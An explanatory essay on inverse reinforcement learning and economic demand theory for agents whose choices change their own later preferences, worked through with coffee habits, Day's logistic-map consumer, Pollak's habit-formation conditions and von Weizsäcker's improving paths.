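# Inferring reward functions from agents whose actions alter their own future preferences

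## What does it mean to infer a reward function from an agent that changes its own preferences?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the area of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from what it does. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Economists had by then been doing much the same thing for over a decade under the name dynamic discrete choice. Nearly all of this work assumes that the agent's preferences exist before observation begins and stay the same throughout. Some agents violate this assumption because their actions change what they will want next.

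People have an inborn aversion to coffee's bitterness, but many who drink it anyway come to like it. Caffeine seems to be a good part of the reason. *Why Do You Drink Caffeine?* reviews experiments in which liking for a new drink rose after a few exposures if the drink contained caffeine and the drinkers were in caffeine withdrawal. In a randomised trial, *Caffeine increases sugar-sweetened beverage consumption in a free-living population*, people given a lemon soft drink with caffeine drank more of it and liked it more than people given a caffeine-free version, although trained tasters could not tell the two apart. So a person who orders coffee every morning in March may have disliked it in January and come to like it partly by drinking it.

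A language-model agent, a text-generating model that carries out tasks, can be in a similar position. Suppose a company uses one to maintain its software and lets it keep a file of notes, which is added to its input at the start of every session. In the first session, the agent happens to pick one testing library over another and notes that the project uses it. In the second session, the agent reads the note, picks the same library again, and perhaps writes a firmer note. Its choices have shifted because of text it wrote itself, without any retraining. This example is invented, but experiments on real models are relevant to it.

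In both cases an observer can watch the agent until its behaviour settles, then fit a reward function to what it does. It is much less clear what the fitted function describes.

### Estimating a reward from choices

A reward function, which economists call a utility function, gives a number to each action in each situation, and IRL models the agent as seeking a high total. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks its actions. To relate the reward function to the policy, the observer needs a behavioural model. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines this as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. IRL works in the opposite direction, inferring a reward function from a policy.

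The usual behavioural model is one of noisy choice. Machine-learning researchers call it Boltzmann rationality and economists call it the logit model. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a) ∝ exp(β · value(a))

The parameter β controls how reliably the agent chooses the action with the highest value. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows, the probability that it picks the best action approaches 1.

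With two options the inversion takes one line. Set β = 1 and divide one probability by the other. The constant of proportionality cancels, which leaves

ln[P(coffee) / P(tea)] = value(coffee) − value(tea)

Someone who chooses coffee over tea on 73 mornings out of 100 has odds of 73 to 27. The estimated difference in reward is the log of those odds, ln(73/27), which is about 1, so coffee is estimated to be worth about one unit more than tea. An even split gives a difference of 0, and 27 coffee mornings out of 100 give about −1.

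Only the difference between the two drinks' rewards is identified, meaning that the data determine a single value for it. Adding ten to both rewards would leave the choice frequencies unchanged. The size of the difference also depends on the assumed noise, since with β = 2 the same hundred mornings imply a difference of half a unit. When choices have consequences, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of everything that follows. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, shows that the log ratio recovers differences in this total. To separate out the reward, the observer also needs to know how the agent discounts the future and what it expects each action to lead to, and even then needs some further restriction on the reward.

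Researchers also disagree about where the noise comes from. In the economists' version, the person always picks the best option, and the choices look random only because they depend on passing circumstances that the person sees and the observer does not. Some IRL methods instead treat the noise as error by the person. The formula is the same, but the economists' version implies that tea was the drinker's best option on those 27 mornings, while the error version implies that choosing it was a mistake.

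All of this assumes that the choices on all hundred mornings come from one policy. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) notes that the vast majority of IRL work assumes stationary agents, including work that relaxes the assumption of optimal choice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of research on human error. Their own agent changes its behaviour only because it is learning about a fixed reward. Now suppose that the drinker's taste itself changed, so that the drinker chose coffee on 27 per cent of mornings in the first half of the record and 73 per cent in the second. The pooled record is an even split, so the estimated difference is 0. That estimate describes someone indifferent between coffee and tea, but this drinker preferred tea in the first half and coffee in the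 second.

### An agent that changes its own preferences

The preference state h is the record of past actions on which present preferences depend. For the drinker, h is a habit, and for the software agent, it is the text in its input, including the notes it has kept. An agent in state h picks the action a that maximises u(a; h), and the state then becomes f(h, a), where f is the update rule. *Characterizing Behavioral Decisions with Choice Data* (Dalton and Ghosal, 2013) uses a simpler version in which the latest action alone determines the state. In that paper, the state can include moods, reference points, beliefs and aspirations.

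To put numbers on the coffee case, let h be the strength of the coffee habit, from 0 (no habit) to 1 (full habit). Tea is always worth 0. Coffee is worth 2h − 1, which is −1 for someone with no habit and +1 for someone with a full habit. Each coffee moves h halfway to 1, and each tea halves h.

A steady state is a pair of an action a and a preference state h in which a is best given h, and taking a leaves h unchanged, so that f(h, a) = h. In this example, coffee with h = 1 and tea with h = 0 are both steady states.

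Which choice is "best" depends on how far the agent looks ahead. An unanticipating agent chooses by its present preferences and ignores how the choice will change them. Starting with no habit, it compares −1 with 0, chooses tea, and never acquires the taste. An anticipating agent takes the change into account. Its first cup is worth −1, the second 0, the third 0.5 and the fourth 0.75, by which point its total exceeds the tea drinker's. It will drink the unpleasant first cup as long as it gives each day more than two-thirds the weight of the day before.

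Foresight can also keep an agent out of a habit. In an example from Dalton and Ghosal, drinking alcohol adds 1 to a person's payoff and being inebriated subtracts 2. Someone who takes their state as given always prefers to drink, because the drink adds 1 whether they are drunk or sober, and they end up inebriated with a payoff of −1. Someone who foresees that drinking causes inebriation compares −1 with 0 and abstains. Abstaining is a steady state for this person, even though their preferences at that moment still favor a drink. For an anticipating agent, "best" in the definition of a steady state must therefore take later effects into account.

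Choice frequencies are harder to interpret when an agent may anticipate changes in its own preferences. If an agent that doesn't anticipate these changes chooses coffee, that is evidence that it likes coffee now, but the same choice by an agent that does anticipate them may show only that it expects to like coffee later.

### What it takes to rationalise the choices

A single fixed reward function v(a) rationalises a set of choices if every one of them is optimal under it. The function may depend on the action and the outward situation, but not on h. (An observer who counts h as part of the situation can use u itself, but that is a different proposal with its own drawbacks.) A degenerate function that gives every action zero makes all behaviour optimal, so a useful v has to rank the chosen action strictly above the alternatives.

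A single steady state always passes this test, because an observer can assign a reward of 1 to whatever action the agent has settled on and 0 to everything else. For the confirmed coffee drinker this gives v(coffee) = 1 and v(tea) = 0, which matches u with the habit fixed at h = 1. The function would fit just as well if the drinker had been born loving coffee. Recording full choice frequencies instead of a single choice does not help. Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can always set each action's reward to the logarithm of its observed probability, and that this trivial reward reproduces any policy exactly in the environment where the data came from.

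An observer can test whether one reward function explains a self-changing agent only if they see the agent settle under several conditions, such as different budgets, sets of options or environments, and require the same reward function v to cover them all. No single v explains someone who settles on coffee when the options are coffee and tea, but on tea when water is also available.

Varying the conditions is also the standard way to narrow down the possible rewards. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics identify a reward up to a constant. The proof assumes that the reward is the same in both. But an agent that spends long enough in each environment to settle may acquire different preferences in each, so the two datasets would not reflect a single reward.

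### Predicting the agent, imitating it, and learning what is good for it

How much a wrong v matters depends on what the observer wants it for.

To predict behaviour under unchanged conditions, an observer needs only the right choice frequencies, and even the trivial logarithmic reward gives those. Frequencies are not enough to predict behaviour under new conditions. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars had varied too little for past data to show the effect of a tax cut, so economists had to estimate buyers' preferences and simulate the effect. A frozen reward can also fail under new conditions. For the coffee drinker, v(coffee) = 1 and v(tea) = 0 correctly predict next Monday's order. If the café then sells only tea for a year before bringing coffee back, the frozen reward implies an immediate return to coffee. But by then the habit has decayed almost to nothing,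 coffee is worth about −1, and the unanticipating drinker stays with tea.

Imitation tolerates larger errors in the reward. Abbeel and Ng wrote *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with tasks like driving in mind, where it is easier to demonstrate the task than to state explicitly how to trade one goal off against another. Skalse and Abate note that, for this purpose, the learnt reward need not match the agent's actual preferences so long as it helps with the copying. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an observer can imitate an agent well without recovering its reward function. Their observer watches an agent whose average shortfall from the best available reward shrinks to zero as it learns. If the observer credits all the reward to whatever the agent did last, and there is only a single recurring situation, the imitator's total shortfall exceeds the agent's own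 by at most one unit. But no algorithm can guarantee that it will recover the reward function itself, because for any algorithm there is some such agent on which the accumulated error keeps growing in proportion to the time spent watching.

The tolerance ends when the environment changes. Rawat and Rust describe a simulated four-legged robot, trained by an imitation method, that failed completely once the experimenters disabled two of its legs. Another problem with imitating a self-changing agent is that the imitator copies the habit along with the skill.

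Learning what is good for the agent is the most demanding aim, because a reward function can predict behaviour very well and still be wrong about what is good for the agent. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A system that infers the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99 per cent of the days correctly. A better behavioural model can sometimes correct the inference. In one simulation by Evans and colleagues, an agent went to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts, while a model that allowed for temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café.

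Those agents have stable preferences that their behaviour obscures. The drinker in Dalton and Ghosal's example is a harder case, since an observer could predict this person's settled behaviour perfectly, yet the person still ends up at −1 when 0 was available. Judging that outcome as worse requires comparing the person's satisfaction in different states, and Dalton and Ghosal explicitly assume that such comparisons make sense. An unanticipating agent's choices do not reveal these comparisons, because each choice ranks actions within a single state. The coffee example relies on the same assumption. It assigns 1 to the confirmed coffee drinker and 0 to the tea drinker. Adding 5 to the value of both drinks at h = 0 would leave all the unanticipating drinker's choices unchanged, but the tea drinker would then be better off than the coffee drinker.

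## Does such an agent settle into a steady state?

An observer who waits for behaviour to settle before fitting a reward assumes that it will. The coffee drinker's behaviour settles because the habit grows when h is above one half and fades when h is below it, which moves the drinker towards one of the two steady states. If h is exactly one half, the drinks tie, and the first cup determines which state the drinker moves towards. Other agents have no steady state, or never reach the one they have.

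### When choices are sure to converge

Dalton and Ghosal give a sufficient condition for an unanticipating agent to have a steady state. It applies when actions and preference states can both be ordered from low to high, as cups of coffee and strengths of habit can, and neither can grow without limit. A higher action must lead to a higher state, and a higher state must never lead the agent to choose a lower action. The second requirement holds if stronger habits never reverse a preference for more. For example, someone who prefers two cups to one with a weak habit must still prefer two to one with a strong habit. Further technical assumptions cover actions with several components and preferences that leave some options unranked. A steady state then exists by Tarski's fixed-point theorem, which states that an order-preserving rule of this kind leaves at least one point unchanged.

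To see why, suppose that a person drinks a whole number of cups a day, from zero to five, and that yesterday's cups determine today's habit. Someone who had none yesterday and has one today will have a stronger habit tomorrow, and so will drink at least one cup then. The same reasoning applies on every later day, so the number of cups never falls. Since it also can't exceed five, it eventually stops changing, and the person has reached a steady state. A person who starts at five and cuts down goes through the same process in reverse, but may stop at a different number.

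Dalton and Ghosal add that under their condition the agent's choices converge. This is right for a single quantity, but with several quantities the argument holds only if they all first change in the same direction. Suppose someone eats as many biscuits each day as they drank coffees the day before, and drinks as many coffees as they ate biscuits the day before. Both responses are increasing, and one of each per day is a steady state. But if the person starts with one coffee and no biscuits, they have one biscuit and no coffee the next day, and keep alternating.

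If a higher state leads to a lower action, there may be no steady state. Dalton and Ghosal describe an investor choosing between a locked asset and an accessible one. With illustrative figures, the locked asset pays 1.3, while the accessible one pays 1.4 if left alone and 1 if cashed early. Holding the accessible asset tempts the investor to cash it early. Expecting to get only 1 from it, the investor switches to the locked asset. This removes the temptation, so the accessible asset looks worth 1.4 again and the investor switches back.

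The only steady state here is random choice. An investor who chose the accessible asset a quarter of the time, and expected to be tempted a quarter of the time, would value both assets at 1.3. But an investor who reacts to the latest state chooses each asset half the time. The pooled choices suggest indifference, as with the drinker whose taste changed halfway through the record. In fact, this investor prefers the locked asset by 0.3 when tempted and the accessible one by 0.1 when not.

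### A consumer who ends up buying only one good

Day (1986), in *A Note on Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing*, worked through several consumers whose tastes follow their purchases, building on Benhabib and Day (1981), in *Rational choice and erratic behaviour*. Each consumer divides an income m between two goods and has the utility function

x^w · y^(1−w)

where x and y are the quantities bought. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the preference state. Under this function the best plan is to spend the share w of income on x and the rest on y. At those amounts the last pound spent on each good adds the same utility, so moving a pound from one to the other gains nothing. An observer can therefore read the current w directly from the consumer's spending.

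In the simplest example, next period's weight is proportional to the amount of x bought, up to a maximum of 1, so that w′ = c·x. If x has price p, the consumer buys w·m/p units of it, which gives

w′ = (c·m/p) · w

The weight changes by the same factor each period, growing if income is above p/c and shrinking if it is below. If p = 1 and c = 0.1, the threshold is 10. A consumer with an income of 12 who starts by spending 20 per cent of it on x spends 24 per cent in the next period, then 29 per cent, and reaches 100 per cent in the ninth period after the start. With an income of 8, the share shrinks by a fifth each period towards zero.

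Both consumers settle, and an observer would conclude that one cares only about x and the other only about y, even though they have the same utility function, update rule and initial taste. Spending nothing on x is also a steady state for the richer consumer, but a single small purchase starts the climb to 1. The existence of a steady state is therefore no evidence that an agent will end up there.

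Day concludes that habit formation leads the rich and the poor in opposite directions. Ysander (1986), in *Comment on Day*, found this unconvincing because it assumes that the norm for how much of the budget to spend on x does not depend on income. If the new weight depended on the share of income spent on x rather than the quantity bought, income would cancel out of the equation and the threshold would disappear.

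### A consumer who never settles

Now let both prices be 1 and let next period's weight depend on the two purchases multiplied together, w′ = k·x·y. The consumer buys x = w·m and y = (1−w)·m, so w′ = k·m²·w(1−w). The share of income spent on x, written z, equals w, and so it follows

z′ = k·m²·z(1−z)

Mathematicians call this rule the logistic map. Buying more of x strengthens the taste for it while x takes less than half of income. Beyond half, buying more weakens the taste, an effect Day calls preference reversal.

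Setting z′ equal to z gives a steady state at z = 1 − 1/(k·m²), provided k·m² is above 1. If the share starts slightly away from it, the rule multiplies the gap by about 2 − k·m² each period. At k·m² = 1.8 the multiplier is 0.2, so the gap soon vanishes. At 3.2 it is −1.2, so the share overshoots and ends up further away than before. The table follows a consumer who starts by spending a fifth of income on x.

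| k·m² | Share spent on x, period by period | Average share | Next share if the consumer spent the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.20, 0.29, 0.37, 0.42, 0.44, settling at 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| 3.2 | 0.20, 0.51, 0.80, 0.51, 0.80, and so on | 0.656 | 0.722 |
| 3.9 | 0.20, 0.62, 0.92, 0.30, 0.82, 0.57, 0.96, 0.16, 0.51, 0.97, 0.10, with no repetition | 0.593 | 0.941 |

The averages in the top two rows describe the consumer's eventual behaviour, and the average in the bottom row covers the ten periods after the start. All three rows could describe the same person at different incomes. If k is 0.018, incomes of 10, 13.3 and 14.7 give the three values of k·m².

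Below 2, Dalton and Ghosal's reasoning explains the convergence. The new share can never exceed k·m²/4, which is then less than one half, so after one period the consumer stays in the range where more x strengthens the taste for x. Between 2 and 3 the share still converges, though it eventually overshoots a little each time. Above 3 the consumer alternates between two shares, then among four, then eight. From about 3.57, Day reports, the sequence may never repeat, depending on where it starts. (Some values in this range, such as 3.83, still lead most starting shares into a short cycle.)

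At 1.8, an observer who averages the choices infers a weight of 0.444, which is the taste the consumer has settled on. At 3.2, the same procedure gives 0.656, but the consumer's actual weight alternates between about 0.513 and 0.799, so the estimate is off by 14 percentage points in every period. The estimate also differs from the steady state of 0.6875, which the consumer keeps missing. A consumer who spent 65.6 per cent of income on x would want to spend 72.2 per cent in the next period. The mismatch is larger at 3.9, where a consumer who spent the average share would next want to spend 94 per cent.

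The average can also mislead about the effect of income. The steady-state formula implies that a higher income raises the share spent on x when the consumer settles. When the consumer alternates between two shares, their average is 1/2 + 1/(2k·m²), so a higher income lowers it. An observer comparing average spending in the two cases would find opposite effects of income, although the update rule is the same.

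Day suggests that a variant of the model could describe alcoholism. Heavy drinking turns the person against alcohol for a while, then the taste slowly returns and eventually grows fast enough to cause another binge. The binges come at irregular intervals, separated by long periods of near-sobriety. Averaging the person's drinking over time would suggest a taste for moderate drinking, which this person hardly ever has.

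### Is variety an objection to steady states?

Day thinks people seek novelty, or at least variety, so pervasively that economists should reject "out of hand" the idea that long-run utility functions exist or that long-run demand is stable. In one of his examples, a person can afford either a skiing trip or a seaside holiday each year and prefers whichever they did not take last time. If a change is worth 3 and a repeat 2, this person alternates forever. Day shows that a planner who foresaw how each holiday affects later tastes would do the same, so the alternation does not suggest a mistake. But someone who pooled the years and inferred indifference might book the seaside every year, giving the person 2 when 3 was available.

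Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, replies that a taste for variety is compatible even with fixed preferences. People are hungry before a meal and full after it, and many like to alternate meat with fish. If the economist measures consumption over periods that cover the whole cycle, the alternation disappears from the data. This method gives stable totals for the holidaymaker, who takes one trip of each kind every two years, but anyone choosing next year's holiday still needs to know about last year's. The method also requires a cycle of definite length, which the consumer at 3.9 does not have.

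How common such agents are is an empirical question. Ysander accepted that Day's examples illustrate possible mechanisms, but asked for theory and econometric studies to show that these mechanisms are probable. He suspected that the real puzzle might be the apparent stability of total demand. Day acknowledged that the existing econometric work was not well suited to testing the question. As for erratic behaviour, researchers have not yet produced definitive evidence of chaos in economics, according to the entry on chaotic dynamics in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*.

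In von Weizsäcker's model, the ratio in which someone buys two goods is proportional to an average of their past ratios raised to a power μ, and convergence depends only on μ. Departures from the steady state fade if 0 ≤ μ < 1. With μ = 1/2, for example, a past ratio four times as high only doubles the present one. He believes that preferences generally come to favour what people already have, and takes stable institutions and predictable behaviour as indirect proof. Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, objects that much behaviour is unpredictable and that institutions change constantly. He adds that even if conduct is fairly predictable, that rules out preferences that systematically turn against past choices, but not every other alternative. Vanberg's objection seems right, so the observer has to check each agent separately.

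Language models can fall into cycles too. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a sentence, then repeatedly paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. They scored how closely each version matched the one two rounds earlier, with 1 for an exact match. For English sentences, the models they list scored between 0.60 and 0.86. A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, so the better evidence of a cycle is that odd-numbered and even-numbered versions formed separate clusters. The alternation persisted when the researchers varied the prompt or switched between models. This is a cycle in wording under a fixed instruction, and the experiment did not measure preferences between outcomes.

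A check under constant conditions may also not carry over to an environment that reacts to the agent. Day imagines a market in which one group owns all of good x and gradually loses its taste for it, while another owns all of good y and loses its taste for that. A trader raises the price of x when demand exceeds supply and lowers it when supply exceeds demand. Whether the price converges depends on a number that combines the trader's speed of adjustment with the stocks of the two goods. If both groups begin by dividing their spending equally and their tastes stay fixed, the price converges as long as this number is below 4. After their tastes have fully shifted, it must be below 2. At 3, the groups' habits make an otherwise stable market unstable, so the price and the purchases keep moving even after each group's tastes have settled.

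To tell whether an agent has settled, an observer needs to know the order of its choices. At k·m² = 3.9 the shares look random when listed by date, but plotting each one against the one before puts them all on a single curve. If the observer knows the form of the update rule, two successive shares are enough to recover the constant. For example, a share of 0.2 followed by 0.624 gives 0.624 / (0.2 × 0.8) = 3.9. Forecasting is much harder. A consumer who starts at 0.200 spends 10 per cent of income on x ten periods later, while one who starts at 0.201 spends 24 per cent. Day credits the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen with seeing as early as 1950 that experience-dependent tastes could obey constant laws and still make quantitative prediction impossible.

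## Can one utility function explain its long-run spending?

Suppose a consumer's tastes depend on their past purchases, but their purchases eventually settle into a steady state at every combination of prices and income. The consumer's long-run demand is what they buy in the steady state at each combination. If a single fixed utility function rationalises this demand, an observer can infer that function and use it to predict where the consumer will settle under new prices. Otherwise there is no such function to infer, however long the observer records the purchases.

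Economists worked on this question between 1967 and 1976. Day (1985), in the working paper *Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing*, credits W. M. Gorman with first showing that a utility function generates long-run demand only under stringent conditions. Von Weizsäcker (1971) proved in *Notes on endogenous change of tastes* that such a function exists under certain conditions in a world of two goods, and conjectured that the result held more widely. Pollak (1976) published a counterexample to the conjecture in *Habit formation and long-run utility functions*. Day credits Pollak's paper and El-Safty's *Adaptive behavior, demand and preferences*, which appeared in the same issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory*, with sharpening Gorman's result.

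It also carried Hammond's *Endogenous tastes and stable long-run choice*, which Day considers a more or less definitive general treatment. Day takes this work to show that stable long-run choice is closely associated with acyclic choice. Choice is acyclic if a consumer never returns to a rejected option while prices and income stay the same. The consumer who alternates between spending 51 and 80 per cent of income on one good fails this condition. But even if a consumer's spending settles at every budget, there may be no utility function that generates their long-run demand.

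### How to test long-run demand

Suppose that the price of tea rises slightly and the consumer receives just enough extra income to go on affording their previous purchases. The change in the amount of coffee they buy is the compensated effect of the price of tea on coffee. If x_i is the amount of good i, p_j the price of good j and m income, this effect is

S_ij = ∂x_i/∂p_j + x_j · ∂x_i/∂m

If one utility function generates the purchases, the compensated effect of the price of tea on the amount of coffee bought must equal the compensated effect of the price of coffee on the amount of tea bought. The consumer needs some income e to stay at a given level of utility. When the price of tea rises by a penny, e rises by a penny for each unit of tea bought. The amount of tea is therefore the slope of e with respect to the price of tea, and likewise for coffee. Both compensated effects are then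 second derivatives of e with respect to the two prices, taken in opposite orders, and the order doesn't change the result.

The matrix of compensated effects must also be negative semidefinite. This means that if several prices change slightly and the consumer is compensated, the sum of each price change times the resulting change in purchases of that good is never positive. A compensated consumer does not, on balance, shift towards goods that have become more expensive.

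In *On Integrability and Changing Tastes*, Kannai, Selden and Wei (2015) credit Hurwicz and Uzawa with establishing in 1971 when a utility function can rationalise a set of demands and how to recover it. The main conditions are symmetry and negative semidefiniteness. Kannai and colleagues add that the conditions generally fail for people whose tastes change over time. But their result concerns purchases planned across several periods, and long-run demand can satisfy the conditions even when tastes change.

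With two goods, symmetry always holds. Multiplying both prices by the same factor, with compensation, leaves purchases unchanged, so p_1·S_11 + p_2·S_12 = 0. A compensated change in p_1 alone leaves the value of purchases at the old prices unchanged, so p_1·S_11 + p_2·S_21 = 0. Subtracting one from the other gives S_12 = S_21. The only condition left to check is that a compensated rise in a good's price does not increase purchases of it.

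This is an easy test to pass. Consider again Day's consumer whose taste for x follows the rule w′ = k·x·y. At every budget where this consumer settles, the purchases are exactly those of someone with the fixed utility function

V(x, y) = x/y − 1/(2k·y²)

With k = 0.018, both prices equal to 1 and an income of 10, maximising V gives 4.44 units of x and 5.56 of y, the amounts the consumer settles on. Day notes that long-run preferences exist for part of this range. But V is very different from the function x^w · y^(1−w) that the consumer maximises in each period, and it does not show that the taste for x ever reverses.

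### Habits that a fixed utility function can imitate

With more goods, some kinds of habit still pass. Suppose that short-run utility is

a_1·log(x_1 − b_1) + a_2·log(x_2 − b_2) + …

where the weights a_i add up to 1. The quantity b_i is an amount of good i that the consumer has come to need, and only purchases beyond it add to utility. Let b_i equal c_i times last period's purchases of the same good, with c_i between 0 and 1.

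In each period the consumer pays for the needed amounts and divides the remaining income, R, according to the weights, so that

p_i · (x_i − b_i) = a_i · R

At a steady state, this period's purchases equal last period's, so b_i = c_i·x_i. Substituting this in and dividing by 1 − c_i gives

p_i · x_i = [a_i / (1 − c_i)] · R

Spending on each good is therefore proportional to a_i/(1 − c_i), whatever the prices and income. A consumer with the fixed utility function w_1·log x_1 + w_2·log x_2 + …, where the weights add up to 1, spends the share w_i of income on good i. Setting the weights to the numbers a_i/(1 − c_i), rescaled to add up to 1, makes this function reproduce long-run demand exactly.

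Suppose someone divides an income of 90 between restaurant meals and everything else, with equal weights, a = (½, ½). Meals are habit-forming and everything else is not, so c = (½, 0). The formula gives 1 for meals and ½ for everything else, which rescale to ⅔ and ⅓. If both prices are 1 and the person starts with no habit, they buy 45 meals, then 56.25, then 59.06, approaching 60. An observer who waits for their spending to settle infers that meals have twice the weight of everything else, although the short-run weights are equal.

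The inferred function correctly predicts where the person's spending settles after a price change, but not how it gets there. If the price of meals doubles, the function predicts an immediate fall to 30 meals, with 30 units of everything else. But because of their habit, the person needs 30 meals in the first period, which cost 60 and leave only 30 to divide between extra meals and everything else. They buy 37.5 meals and halve everything else to 15 units, a cut the inferred function misses. In the next period they buy about 32 meals and 26 units of everything else, and they then approach 30 of each.

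### Pollak's condition

Pollak's theorem shows how special this case is. It builds on the model in his earlier paper, *Habit Formation and Dynamic Demand Functions* (1970), and assumes that habits are linear, as in the restaurant example, and that purchases of each good rise in a straight line with income at given prices (linear Engel curves). Under these assumptions, a utility function rationalises long-run demand if and only if that demand is the steady state of short-run demands generated by an additive utility function, which is a sum of separate terms, one for each good.

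Additivity matters because of the division by 1 − c_i. In the logarithmic example, how much of a good the consumer buys beyond the needed amount depends on that good's own price and on R, and other prices affect it only through R. Habit multiplies this quantity by a constant, and changing the good's weight has the same effect. If two goods are useful only together, habit can change the proportions in which the consumer buys them, and changing the weights may not reproduce that effect.

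This illustrative example does not come from Pollak. Someone buys bread, cheese and other things. Each month they eat a minimum amount of bread plain, equal to half the bread they ate the month before. They eat any further bread in sandwiches, each made from one unit of bread and one of cheese. After paying for the plain bread, they spend half of their remaining income on sandwiches and half on other things, which maximises the number of sandwiches multiplied by the amount of other things. The table shows the monthly purchases they settle into at two sets of prices, with income at 100 and the price of other things at 1 in both cases.

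| Price of bread | Price of cheese | Bread bought | Cheese bought | Other things bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 1.4 | 0.2 | 43.5 | 21.7 | 34.8 |

In the long run, this person always buys two units of bread for each unit of cheese, and that combination costs 3 at both sets of prices, so each row's purchases cost exactly 100 at the other row's prices. The person can therefore afford either row's purchases at either set of prices, but settles on the top row's when bread costs 1 and the bottom row's when it costs 1.4. A fixed utility function that explained both choices would have to rank each set of purchases strictly above the other.

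The "only if" part of the theorem must concern habits whose strength can differ between goods. If every good were equally habit-forming, dividing by 1 − c_i would change all purchases in the same proportion, and rescaling them to fit the budget would cancel the change. Long-run demand could then pass even if utility were not additive. The "if" part requires each good's habit to depend on past purchases of that same good, because additive utility is not enough when one good creates a need for another.

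### Habits that spill over from one good to another

To see this, suppose that there are three goods with equal weights in the logarithmic utility function, and that buying one good creates a need for another, as buying a printer creates a need for ink. Let

b_1 = ½·x_2, b_2 = ½·x_3, b_3 = ½·x_1

where the amounts on the right are last period's purchases. This is again an illustration and not Pollak's own counterexample.

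At a steady state, x_1 − ½·x_2 is proportional to 1/p_1, and corresponding equations hold for the other two goods. Solving the three equations together gives

x_1 = (m/D) · (4/p_1 + 2/p_2 + 1/p_3)

x_2 = (m/D) · (1/p_1 + 4/p_2 + 2/p_3)

x_3 = (m/D) · (2/p_1 + 1/p_2 + 4/p_3)

where D is whatever number makes total spending equal m. When all prices are 1, D is 21 and the consumer buys m/3 of each good. A small change in a single price does not alter D at that point, which makes the compensated effects easy to calculate.

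If p_2 rises, purchases of good 1 fall at a rate of 2m/21. The compensation adds back m/9, because the consumer receives m/3 per unit of price increase and spends a third of any extra income on good 1. So S_12 = m/63, or about 0.016 per unit of income. If p_1 rises, purchases of good 2 fall at a rate of m/21 and the compensation again adds back m/9, so S_21 = 4m/63, or about 0.063 per unit of income. The complete matrix, per unit of income, follows.

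| Compensated effect on | of price 1 | of price 2 | of price 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good 1 | −0.079 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| Good 2 | 0.063 | −0.079 | 0.016 |
| Good 3 | 0.016 | 0.063 | −0.079 |

The Slutsky matrix for long-run spending is not symmetric, so no utility function fits. It is negative semidefinite, however, so an observer who checked only whether the consumer buys less of goods that become more expensive would find nothing wrong.

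Suppose the consumer starts with an income of £10,000. The price of good 1 rises gradually by 10 per cent, then the price of good 2 does the same. The price of good 1 then falls gradually to its original level, followed by the price of good 2. At each small step, we adjust the consumer's income so that they can just afford their current purchases, and wait for their spending to settle. For someone with a fixed utility function, these adjustments would keep utility constant throughout, and income would end at exactly £10,000. This consumer instead ends with about £4 more, or about £4 less if the prices change in the opposite order.

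### Improvement paths

The examples of failure leave open whether some general property of changing preferences guarantees a long-run utility function. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) proposed a property that works for any number of goods, which is that no "improving path" leads back to the purchases it started from. Such a path is a series of changes in what someone buys, starting from purchases they are accustomed to. At every moment the person, judging by their tastes at that moment, considers their present purchases at least as good as those they have just left, and the final change is a definite improvement.

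His theorem assumes this property, continuous preferences in which more is always better, and a single best choice at each budget. It also assumes that, at each budget, the consumer's purchases converge to one point that doesn't depend on their initial tastes, a condition that the coffee drinker with two steady states fails. Under these assumptions, there is a function V that generates long-run demand, and V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when an improving path leads from x to y. Whether V measures how well off the person is depends on further assumptions about comparing different tastes.

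The proof turns inconsistent choices into a circular path. Suppose that someone settles on purchases y at a budget that would also have allowed x. Now suppose they are accustomed to x and receive a budget slightly smaller than that one. If the reduction is small enough, they can still buy something they prefer to x. As they adapt, each new choice is at least as good, by their tastes at the time, as any earlier one, since all of those remain affordable. Once they are close to settling, the full budget is restored and they move to y, which they strictly prefer. So whenever someone settles on y when x is affordable, an improving path leads from x to y. If they also settled on x when z was affordable, and on z when y was affordable, joining the three paths would bring them back to x, which the assumption rules out. The same argument rules out longer cycles, so V exists by a standard theorem of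 revealed preference.

The person who buys bread and cheese follows a circular path. They start with the purchases in the top row of the table and then face the prices in the bottom row. They can still afford their old purchases, but now prefer to buy 42.5 units of bread, 22.5 of cheese and 36 of other things. This raises the product of sandwiches and other things from 800 to 810. As their bread habit grows, they settle on the purchases in the bottom row. When the original prices return, their new choice raises the product from 756 to 766, and they drift back to the purchases in the top row. They welcomed both price changes, but neither left them with a lasting gain.

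Assuming that no improving path is circular is close to assuming the conclusion, because the assumption covers every possible sequence of changes, and an observer who could check them all could test long-run demand directly. In his 2013 paper, von Weizsäcker therefore starts from a condition on pairs of options. He calls preferences adaptive if anyone who prefers y to x while accustomed to x still prefers y once accustomed to y. For instance, someone living in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after settling there. Fixed preferences are adaptive too. In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014), he summarises the result that improvement sequences are free of cycles if and only if preferences are adaptive.

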